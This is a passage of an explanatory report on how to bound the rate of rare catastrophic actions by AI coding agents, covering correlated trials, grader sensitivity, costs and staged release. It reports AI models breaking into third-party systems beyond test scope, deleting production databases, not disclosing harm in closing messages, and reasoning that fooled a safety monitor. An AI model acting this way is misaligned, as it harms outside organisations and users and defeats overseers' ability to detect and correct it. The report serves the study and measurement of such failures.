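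None of these figures is for a catastrophic action. The closest evidence comes from the replications by Wang and colleagues, in which few of the harmful sessions were rare slips. This suggests a high correlation, but harm was common in most of those scenarios, and the correlation might be different for a one-in-a-million deletion.

With a fixed budget, building more scenarios is therefore better than repeating old ones. In a 400-run example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. A developer who runs every scenario once has *m* = 1 and a design effect of 1, whatever ρ is.

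### Why a clean record cannot reveal the correlation

Estimating ρ means comparing how much the failure rate varies between scenarios with how much the outcomes vary overall. In a record with no failures, neither varies, so the estimate is 0/0. An agent with one rare trigger and an agent with a small uniform risk leave the same record of three million zeros, so no calculation on that record can tell the two agents apart.

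Health statisticians meet the same problem when a survey finds no cases of a disease. According to slides published by FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methodology, the effective sample size is then undefined, and analysts should use the plain sample size when checking whether the survey is large enough. Doing the same for the coding agent would mean assuming ρ = 0, the value most favorable to the agent.

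The cautious alternative is to assume ρ = 1 and count scenarios instead of runs. A developer could also measure ρ for a milder, more common action, such as deleting a scratch table, but would have to argue that production deletions cluster no more strongly than scratch-table deletions.

Even a correct ρ does not fully determine the bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting the effective number of trials into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which expects a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence instead, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario's failure probability comes from a smooth curve called a beta distribution. For the clean 3,000-by-1,000 test with ρ = 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of about one in 43,000. Using the effective number of trials, the shortcut taken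 in the table, gives one in 9,900. The shortcut is almost exactly right if each scenario either never leads to a deletion or leads to one in 10% of runs, the worst pattern for that correlation. Since a clean record cannot rule this pattern out, the shortcut is the safer of the two methods.

### Causes shared by different scenarios

Different scenarios can be near-copies of each other. Kaur notes that test prompts usually come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 3.4. If a language model writes three million scenarios from 200 templates, the developer should treat each template as a cluster, even though no two scenarios are identical.

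In human testing, according to Kaur, an expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, choosing each based on the last, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

In the worst case, one shared cause determines the result of every episode. Suppose the developer builds all three million sandboxes from a single image, and a mistake in that image gives the agent read-only access to the database. The agent can't delete anything, however reckless it is, so the test is certain to record no deletions. Repeating the test won't expose the mistake. The developer has to check beforehand that a deletion is possible, for instance by having a script perform one in a sample of the sandboxes.

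### Failures the grader misses

Let *c* be the share of failures that the grader catches, which statisticians call its sensitivity. An episode then produces a recorded failure with probability *cp*, so an agent has a chance of about e<sup>−*ncp*</sup> of finishing *n* episodes with none on record. Keeping this chance below 5% at the limit requires

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p_0\,c}$$

For a limit of one in a million, the test needs 3 million episodes if the grader catches every deletion, 3.3 million if it catches 90%, and 6 million if it catches half. Gemini 3.5 Flash disclosed the harm in its closing message in only 59 of 136 harmful sessions. A developer who relied on such messages to detect deletions would need 6.9 million episodes at that rate.

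This formula assumes that *c* is an average over the failures the agent actually causes. If a grader catches every deletion made by a direct command but none made by a test suite's setup step, its *c* is high for an agent that deletes mostly by direct command. For an agent that deletes only through setup steps, *c* is zero, and no number of episodes is enough to bound the failure rate.

Whatever causes an agent to fail can also cause the grader to miss the failure. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on transcripts of the break-ins described earlier. On the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model wrongly insisted in its written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

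Asking the grader again is a weak remedy because it may repeat its mistakes. If a grader misses 20% of deletions at random, two independent readings both miss only 4%, but if it always misses the same ones, two readings still miss 20%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design-effect formula to repeated verdicts by one model instead of repeated runs. It calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. Pooling the two groups would make an accurate grader's verdicts look highly correlated because they are right each time.

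### False alarms

A grader also flags harmless episodes. In the database example, this can happen when a user asks the agent to remove old records and the grader classifies the deletion as unauthorised. If the grader flags one in every 1,000 harmless episodes, a test of three million episodes produces about 3,000 false alarms. An agent exactly at the limit would make about three unauthorised deletions in the same test.

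If nobody reviews the 3,000 flags, any of them might be a real deletion. Counting them all as failures gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 970, so the bound cannot be lower than the false-alarm rate.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to correct for the grader's errors instead of reviewing every flag. They start from a relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of episodes flagged is

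$$\varphi = c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{\varphi - f}{c - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. They have people label a calibration set and use it to estimate *c* and *f*. With *n*<sub>0</sub> harmless episodes and *n*<sub>1</sub> failures in that set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

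$$\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + p^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{n_1}\right]$$

This works well when failures are common. In one of their examples, the grader is wrong on 30% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones, and about 200 labelled examples narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many cheap model verdicts, using constrained maximum likelihood.

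When *p* is one in a million, the middle term dominates. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless episodes and *f* comes out at one in 1,000. The standard error of *f* is then about 0.03%, roughly 300 times the limit the developer hopes to prove. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the upper bound for an agent that never deletes anything would typically be about one in 1,700, and running more agent episodes would hardly lower it.

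*Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, *f* + (*c* − *f*)*p*<sub>0</sub>. With the same grader, three million episodes produce an average of 3,000 flags for an agent that never fails and 3,002.7 for an agent at the limit, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 55 in either direction. Even if the developer knew *f* exactly, telling the two agents apart would take about 3.3 billion episodes.

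Reviewing all the flags avoids this problem. If a person examines each of the 3,000 and finds no deletion, the false alarms have taken time to check but have not loosened the bound. But the review becomes part of the grader. If the model catches 90% of deletions and the reviewers recognise 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 81%, and the test needs 3.7 million episodes. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real deletion may well do worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people had sometimes dismissed automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

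### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

The correction methods usually estimate *c* from the failures in a labelled sample. A random sample of 10,000 episodes from an agent whose deletion rate is at the limit has a 1% chance of containing any deletions. If the sample contains none, the estimate of sensitivity is 0/0, as the estimate of correlation was.

The developer therefore has to plant failures. A script, or a second agent instructed to do so, can delete production rows in the middle of an otherwise normal episode, which then goes to the grader among thousands of ordinary ones. Since *c* describes only episodes that are failures, it doesn't matter that failures are far more common among the planted episodes than in the real test. If human reviewers also check the planted episodes without knowing which ones they are, the result covers the whole procedure.

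The rule of three also applies to the grader. If it catches all 60 planted deletions, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. If it catches 57, the bound is about 12%. When its calibration data contain no missed cases, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) carries the remaining uncertainty into the final interval instead of treating the sensitivity as exactly 100%.

The claim about the agent now rests on two bounds, and either could be wrong by chance. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the developer can allow 4.5% for the bound from the agent's episodes and 0.5% for the bound from the planted ones. If the grader catches all 60 planted deletions, the developer can rely on a sensitivity of at least 91.6%, and the test needs 3.39 million clean episodes. If it catches all of 300, the test needs 3.16 million, so the 240 extra planted deletions save more than 200,000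 agent episodes.

These figures hold only if the planted failures resemble real ones. Sixty copies of the same deletion command count as one trial of the grader, just as 60 runs of a single scenario may count as one trial of the agent. The planted deletions should include indirect ones, such as a test suite that recreates a table, and should come with the explanations a failing agent would write, because the explanation changed the result in Anthropic's monitor test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* recommends statistical correction only where the calibration data represent the target and are large enough. If nobody has yet seen the agent take an action, the developer can only argue that the planted examples are representative.

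### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 shows how much these choices affect a real estimate. The six break-ins made up three incidents, since four of them came from the same exercise and hit the same organisation. Counting all six break-ins separately in 141,006 runs gives the 95% upper bound of about one in 12,000 already mentioned, while counting three incidents gives about one in 18,000.

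The second figure looks better because it counts the four related runs as one failure while still counting every successful run as a separate trial. For consistency, related successes should also count once, which would make the denominator the number of different exercises. Anthropic does not give that number in its July account. With 1,000 exercises, for example, three incidents would give an upper bound of 0.8% per exercise.

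A rough correction keeps runs as the unit and estimates the design effect from the failures themselves. The incidents involved 4, 1 and 1 runs. Dividing the sum of their squares, 18, by their sum, 6, gives a design effect of 3. The data are then equivalent to about two failures in 47,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of about one in 7,500. Three incidents are far too few to estimate the design effect reliably, but the correction rightly weakens the bound to account for clustering, whereas dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs makes the bound look stronger.

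These numbers do not measure how often Claude attacks real systems in ordinary use. All the incidents depended on the misconfigured internet connection, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened had the environments been sealed as intended. The exercises also came from a single outside partner, and their prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. A properly sealed run could not produce this failure, so it is not evidence of how a model with internet access behaves.

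The rate among exposed runs depends on how many runs were exposed. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, a broader condition than the misconfiguration behind the incidents. If all of them had been exposed in the same way, the observed rate would be one in 23,500. If 10,000 had been, it would be one in 1,700, and if 1,000 had been, one in 170. The rate could be higher still in the circumstances of the attacks. When Anthropic simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that this rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour.

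The rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher than in the exercises. Customers seldom ask Claude to break into anything, and the released models have safeguards that these test versions lacked. Anthropic also describes cybersecurity tests as unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. But many ordinary agents have internet access all the time. To estimate the rate for customers from the test rate, we would need to know how often each dangerous combination of circumstances arises in their work, which the review did not measure.

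Anthropic also did not know about the failures until it reviewed the runs. It began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and found the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had applied the rule of three to the same runs before the review, with no known failures, it would have calculated an upper bound of one in 47,000, which is half the rate it later observed.

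That calculation leaves out the grader's sensitivity. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally used automated review only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A review that reads one transcript in ten can catch at most a tenth of the failures, however well it grades those it reads. With *c* = 0.1, a clean record of 141,006 runs supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one in 4,700.

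The July search was also incomplete, because it missed the seventh run, which was a fourth incident. The later scan of 481 million transcripts first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is a small planted-failure test. That result gives a 95% lower confidence bound of only 47% on the scan's sensitivity. Even that is generous, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan.

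An organisation that reports finding nothing needs to publish the same details. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, announced in August 2026 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. The announcement gives neither the number of runs scanned nor the share of such attacks that the scan would have caught, so it does not yet support an upper bound on their rate.

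## What millions of agent episodes cost

Bounding the rate of catastrophic actions at one in a million takes at least three million episodes without a catastrophic action. At late-2026 prices, those episodes cost from a few million dollars to more than a billion, depending mainly on the model and how long the agent works on each task.

### The parts of the bill

Model developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. The text a model reads (its input) has one price, and the text it writes (its output) has a higher one. An episode also needs a machine to run on and a grader, and people have to look at the episodes that the grader flags. For *n* episodes, the total cost is

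$$n\,\bigl(\pi_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}} + \pi_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}} + E + G\bigr) + n\,\varphi\,H$$

Here *t* is the number of tokens per episode and π the price per token, for input and output separately. *E* is the cost of the environment, *G* the cost of grading one episode, φ the share of episodes flagged, and *H* the cost of one human review. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the token part of this formula as a standard measure of an agent's efficiency.

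Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the mid-range Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. Three million such sessions would cost about $1.7 million.

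Agents on long tasks use far more tokens than that, because an agent calls its model once per step and each call sends the whole history again. If every call adds *a* tokens to the history, *k* calls send about *ak*²/2 input tokens, so an episode twice as long costs about four times as much. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models on tasks with a three-hour time limit. The first hour accounted for 18% of the spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%. If the history grew steadily from nothing, the shares would be 11%, 33% and 56%.

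With caching, the provider stores the history between calls and charges much less to read it again. For Opus 5.5, for example, the price is $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4. Suppose the coding agent makes 50 calls in half an hour. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including 500 that the model writes. The calls then send 2.95 million input tokens, but only 108,000 of these are new. The table assumes that Opus 5.5 also grades each episode by reading the transcript once, that it flags one episode in 1,000, and that a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each flag.

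| Part | Per episode | Three million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New input, including the charge for storing it | $0.54 | $1.6 million |
| Earlier history, read from the cache | $0.57 | $1.7 million |
| Output | $0.50 | $1.5 million |
| Environment, at Anthropic's $0.08 an hour | $0.04 | $0.1 million |
| Grading | $0.44 | $1.3 million |
| Human review | $0.02 | $0.1 million |
| Total | $2.11 | $6.3 million |

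Without caching, the same test would cost $38 million. A program that compares the database before and after each episode would remove most of the grading cost. The environment is cheap here because the agent needs only a small machine. OpenAI's containers cost from $0.03 to $1.92 per 20 minutes, depending on memory. Half an hour on the largest costs $2.88, more than everything else in the table combined.

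Discounts for delayed processing don't suit agents well, because each call depends on the result of the previous one. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if the customer accepts a two-hour completion window, but 50 calls in a row could then take 100 hours. Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests but doesn't offer the discount on its hosted agent sessions.

### What evaluators have paid

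*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 episodes on nine benchmarks, run for about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the leaderboard's records to compare costs on individual benchmarks. The median ranged from $0.18 for a competitive programming problem to $3.26 for fixing a bug from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheapest agent cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive cost $32.

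Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected newer figures for three leading models in *EarlyEval*. The models cost $1.43 to $1.87 per task on SWE-bench Verified and $1.19 to $12.48 on Commit0, where the agent writes whole software libraries. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) puts the average cost of a long AI research task between $3.90 and $89.90, depending on the model. Li and colleagues' tasks cost $48.41 on average, ranging from $3.71 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 with GPT-6 Astra.

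| Evaluation | Cost per episode | Cost of three million |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, nine benchmarks | $1.84 | $5.5 million |
| Shi and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | $1.43 to $1.87 | $4.3 million to $5.6 million |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | $3.90 to $89.90 | $12 million to $270 million |
| Li and colleagues | $3.71 to $397.16 | $11 million to $1.2 billion |

Both evaluations priced all input at the full rate, so their figures for long tasks are too high for a developer who uses caching. GPT-6 Astra used 39.4 million tokens per task. At its list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, almost all of the $397 cost per task must have come from input. OpenAI charges a tenth as much for that model's cached input, so a perfect cache would reduce the cost to roughly $43. Real savings would be smaller, because text costs more than the cached price the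 first time the model reads it.

Models also differ in how much they write. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 225,000. At $20 per million output tokens, that output would cost $0.74 per task for GPT-5.5 and $4.50 for Claude Opus 4.8, not counting input tokens.

### Total cost and time

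The table below lists the cost of a test with no failures at 95% confidence, using a round price per episode. The last column assumes half-hour episodes.

| Limit | At $1 an episode | At $10 | At $100 | Time with 10,000 running in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $300,000 | $3 million | $30 million | 15 hours |
| 1 in a million | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million | 150 hours |

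A small company can afford to test for a limit of one in 1,000. A large developer can afford to test for one in a million if the episodes are short. Testing for one in a billion would cost $3 billion even at $1 per episode.

Three million half-hour episodes take 1.5 million agent-hours. Running 10,000 episodes at once would take a little over six days, but few evaluators have that capacity. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut their evaluations from weeks to hours. On 500 machines, this test would take four months. If each episode lasted ten hours, as the shortest of the Claude break-ins did, the test would take four months even on 10,000 machines.

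Unlike adding machines, faster inference shortens individual episodes. It cuts the time agents spend waiting for the model, which took up 48% to 76% of each run in Li and colleagues' tests. Anthropic sells a mode that generates output up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price.

### Costs that cheaper inference leaves in place

Token prices have fallen quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens when Kapoor and colleagues used it in 2025, almost four times the price of Opus 5.5. But agents now attempt longer tasks. Kapoor and colleagues' episodes used about 115,000 tokens each, while Li and colleagues' averaged 27.3 million. Li and colleagues used a benchmark of deliberately long tasks, so the comparison overstates the general trend, but a developer who wants a bound for day-long jobs has to run tests of that length.

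The cost of human review depends on wages, so a cheaper model doesn't reduce it. This cost is minor if the grader flags one episode in 1,000, but if it flags 5%, reviewers have to read 150,000 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, that takes 50,000 hours and costs $3 million.

Realistic environments can cost more than the tokens. The formula above covers only running them, and somebody also has to build them. The developer can save by running each scenario many times, but correlated runs carry less information. If building a scenario costs *B*, one run costs *K*, and runs on the same scenario have correlation ρ, then *m* runs per scenario bring the cost of one effective trial to

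$$\frac{(B+mK)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}{m}$$

which is lowest at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{B\,(1-\rho)}{K\rho}}$$

If a scenario costs $100 to build, a run costs $2 and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, it is best to do about 21 runs per scenario. An effective trial then costs about $20, and establishing a limit of one in a million costs $61 million instead of $6 million. If the price of a run falls to $0.20, the best number of runs rises to 67, but the total drops only to $39 million, because most of the money goes on building scenarios. Language models can help build them, though scenarios from the same template may fail together.

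Methods that make ordinary benchmarks cheaper are little help with rare failures. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranks agents well. But it also changes the task distribution, so the failure rate on the remaining tasks doesn't determine the rate on the original set.

Shi and colleagues instead stop an episode once a classifier can predict whether the agent will solve the task. Their method removes 13% to 26% of the steps, and its predictions are right 89% to 97% of the time. In their example, the agent fixed a bug at step 23 of a 45-step run and spent the remaining steps testing. Stopping at step 23 is sensible for checking whether the fix works, but an episode that stops early can't count as a clean trial for an action that may come later. In the rebuilt Replit incident, running the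 tests after the fix erased the production records.

### New versions

Episodes run on one model don't count toward the bound for the next, so a developer must pay for the full test again with each new model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the third model in the Fable 5 series, after 5 and 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*) and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer who switches models four times a year and pays $30 million per test spends $120 million a year to keep the same claim current.

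Prompts and tools change even more often. Shi and colleagues describe development cycles with dozens of benchmark runs, as teams adjust the prompt, the program around the model or the model itself. Even at $6.3 million each, two dozen tests would cost $151 million, so the full test is practical only for a version the developer intends to release and then leave unchanged for a while.

### Customers' episodes as trials

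Once customers use the agent, their episodes can also serve as trials. Customers pay for the tokens and supply the environments, and their tasks are the ones for which the failure rate matters. The developer still pays for grading and review. But a failure can now destroy a real database.

The product can reduce that harm by holding every destructive command until a person approves it. The developer can still count each unauthorised deletion the agent attempts as a failure, even if the person stops it. If people stop nine in ten of these attempts, an agent that attempts one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 episodes completes one per million episodes.

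A staged release uses a clean record of *N* episodes to justify a further stage of limited size. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/*N*, so an agent at that bound would cause 3*M*/*N* failures on average in a stage of *M* episodes. The plan below starts from 30,000 clean test episodes. Each stage doubles the record except the last, which brings it to three million clean episodes.

| Clean episodes so far | Upper bound | Episodes in next stage | Expected failures at the upper bound | Expected failures at 1 in 100,000 | Expected failures at 1 in a million |
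|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 240,000 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 480,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 480,000 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 960,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 960,000 | 3 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| 1,920,000 | 1 in 640,000 | 1,080,000 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 1.08 |

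A dangerous agent rarely reaches the large stages. One that fails once in 100,000 episodes has a 9% chance of still having a clean record after 240,000 episodes, and a 0.8% chance after 480,000. Allowing for the chance of getting that far, the expected number of failures in a stage is

$$M\,p\,(1-p)^N \le \frac{M}{eN} \approx 0.37\,\frac{M}{N}$$

whatever the true failure probability *p*. If each stage doubles the record, the failures add up to at most about 1.4 on average over the whole release. If each stage multiplies the record by ten, the worst case is about 4.3.

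These totals assume that the developer checks for failures only at the end of each stage. A developer who noticed every failure immediately could stop at the first one, and the size of the stages would hardly matter. But failures can go unnoticed for a long time, as the break-ins did at two of the affected organisations, and smaller stages limit how many can accumulate. If three expected failures is too many, the developer can make each stage a tenth the size of the existing record. This lowers the expected number of failures per stage to 0.3, but it takes 49 stages to get from 30,000 episodes to three million.

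Checking the record between stages doesn't weaken the 95% confidence as long as the first failure ends the release. The developer can publish a bound below the true failure rate only if the agent completes enough episodes without a failure to reach the first such bound, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The calculation assumes that the next customers resemble the earlier ones. If the first stage goes to volunteers with small projects and good backups, its clean record is weak evidence about large companies with complicated databases. And if customers report only half of all deletions, each stage provides only as much evidence as a fully reported stage half its size.

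### The driving comparison

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to the summary of the report in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, since 3/0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

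Waymo accumulated 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 by running a taxi service. It calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of around 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

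This is strong evidence about injuries, because there are enough crashes to estimate a rate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from average human drivers.

Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one version would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles. If Waymo updated the software monthly, each version would drive about 17 million miles. If a version had no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on its death rate, based on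 those miles alone, would be about 16 times the human rate.

A bad update can also go unnoticed in a long record. Suppose the newest version has driven 4 million of the 271 million miles and causes five times as many injury crashes per mile as the earlier ones. It would add about 11 crashes to a total of 185, which is within normal random variation. Counting the new version's crashes separately would reveal the problem, since there would be about 14 where 3 would be normal, but the same comparison for deaths would show nothing for years.

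The combined mileage does show that the versions Waymo released were, on average, weighted by distance, much less likely than human drivers to injure people in the places where they drove. It is also some evidence that Waymo's process for developing and checking updates works. Applying the result to the next version requires a further argument that the update has made nothing worse. Waymo calls its mileage data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that also draws on other evidence, to decide whether the software is ready.

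## What a clean record adds to earlier evidence

The developer of the coding agent usually has some evidence about how often it fails before testing begins. Earlier versions may have worked for months without deleting a database, or the agent may need a person's approval for destructive commands. The rule of three ignores this evidence. Bayesian statistics includes it through a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. After *n* clean episodes, the tester multiplies the prior probability of each rate *p* by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that an agent with that rate would have a clean record, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This rescaled distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the limit, which a confidence level does not.

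### An even chance of a second run like the first

The simplest prior treats every failure rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *n* clean episodes, the posterior density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the probability that the rate is above a limit *b* is (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>. For a limit of one in a million, that probability falls to 5% after 2,995,730 clean episodes, one fewer than the exact version of the rule of three requires.

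The same posterior also predicts what happens next. Averaging (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> over it gives the chance that the next *m* episodes are clean:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When *m* = *n*, this probability is barely more than one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the equivalent result for hours of operation: software that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing.

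After three million clean episodes, the coding agent therefore has an even chance of deleting a database within the next three million, or three days of use at a million episodes a day. This is compatible with a 95% probability that its failure rate is under one in a million. An agent that fails on average once in three million episodes is well under that limit but still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next three million. The chance of no deletions stays at or above 95% for only about the next 158,000 episodes, or less than four hours of use.

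Before the test starts, a uniform prior gives the agent only a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the limit, so it is less neutral than it may look. Other standard priors make that chance much higher. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for proportions, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. A prior can also spread its weight evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is as plausible as one between one in a million and one in 100,000.

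| Prior | Probability of meeting a limit of 1 in a million before the test | Clean episodes needed to raise it to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 3.00 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.06% | 1.92 million |
| Even over orders of magnitude, down to 1 in a billion | 33% | 770,000 |
| Even over orders of magnitude, down to 1 in a trillion | 50% | 400,000 |

The last two priors differ only in how far down they extend, and no practical test could show which is right, yet one requires almost twice as many episodes as the other. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn about this problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The data soon outweigh the prior when many failures are on record, but when there are few or none, an assumption made for mathematical convenience can decide the result.

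### Ultra-reliable software

In 1993, two papers examined whether anyone could show that flight software fails catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first considered direct testing. If the software is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

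Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. They fitted one to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. According to the model, the program would reach the required failure rate once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

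Redundancy looked more promising, but programmers make related mistakes, so separately written programs may not fail independently. If three programs vote on each output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system would fail about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that the paper describes, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably record no joint failure.

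These results are less discouraging for the coding agent than for an aircraft. Thousands of copies of the agent can run at once, and one failure in a million half-hour episodes is one in 500,000 hours. Butler and Finelli call that moderate reliability, and reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one in ten million hours. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out testing a one-in-a-million limit directly, but it applies fully to a limit of one in 100 million episodes, where testing would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if each episode were cheap.

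Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong a prior must be when the test is too short to support a claim by itself. In their example, the software should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but there is time to test it for only 1,000. One prior that would give even odds after a clean test already gave the software a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gave it 49.9%, so the tester had to believe almost the whole claim beforehand.

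Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program judging the results could be trusted. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

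### Using only the part of a prior that someone can defend

Few experts could justify a complete prior for the coding agent, but an expert might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that it deletes a database in at most one episode in ten million." Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method picks the one that gives the least favourable result.

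Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), in response to a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands for the reactor's protection software. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that anyone fairly confident in that limit could safely treat the weaker limit of one in 1,000 as certain.

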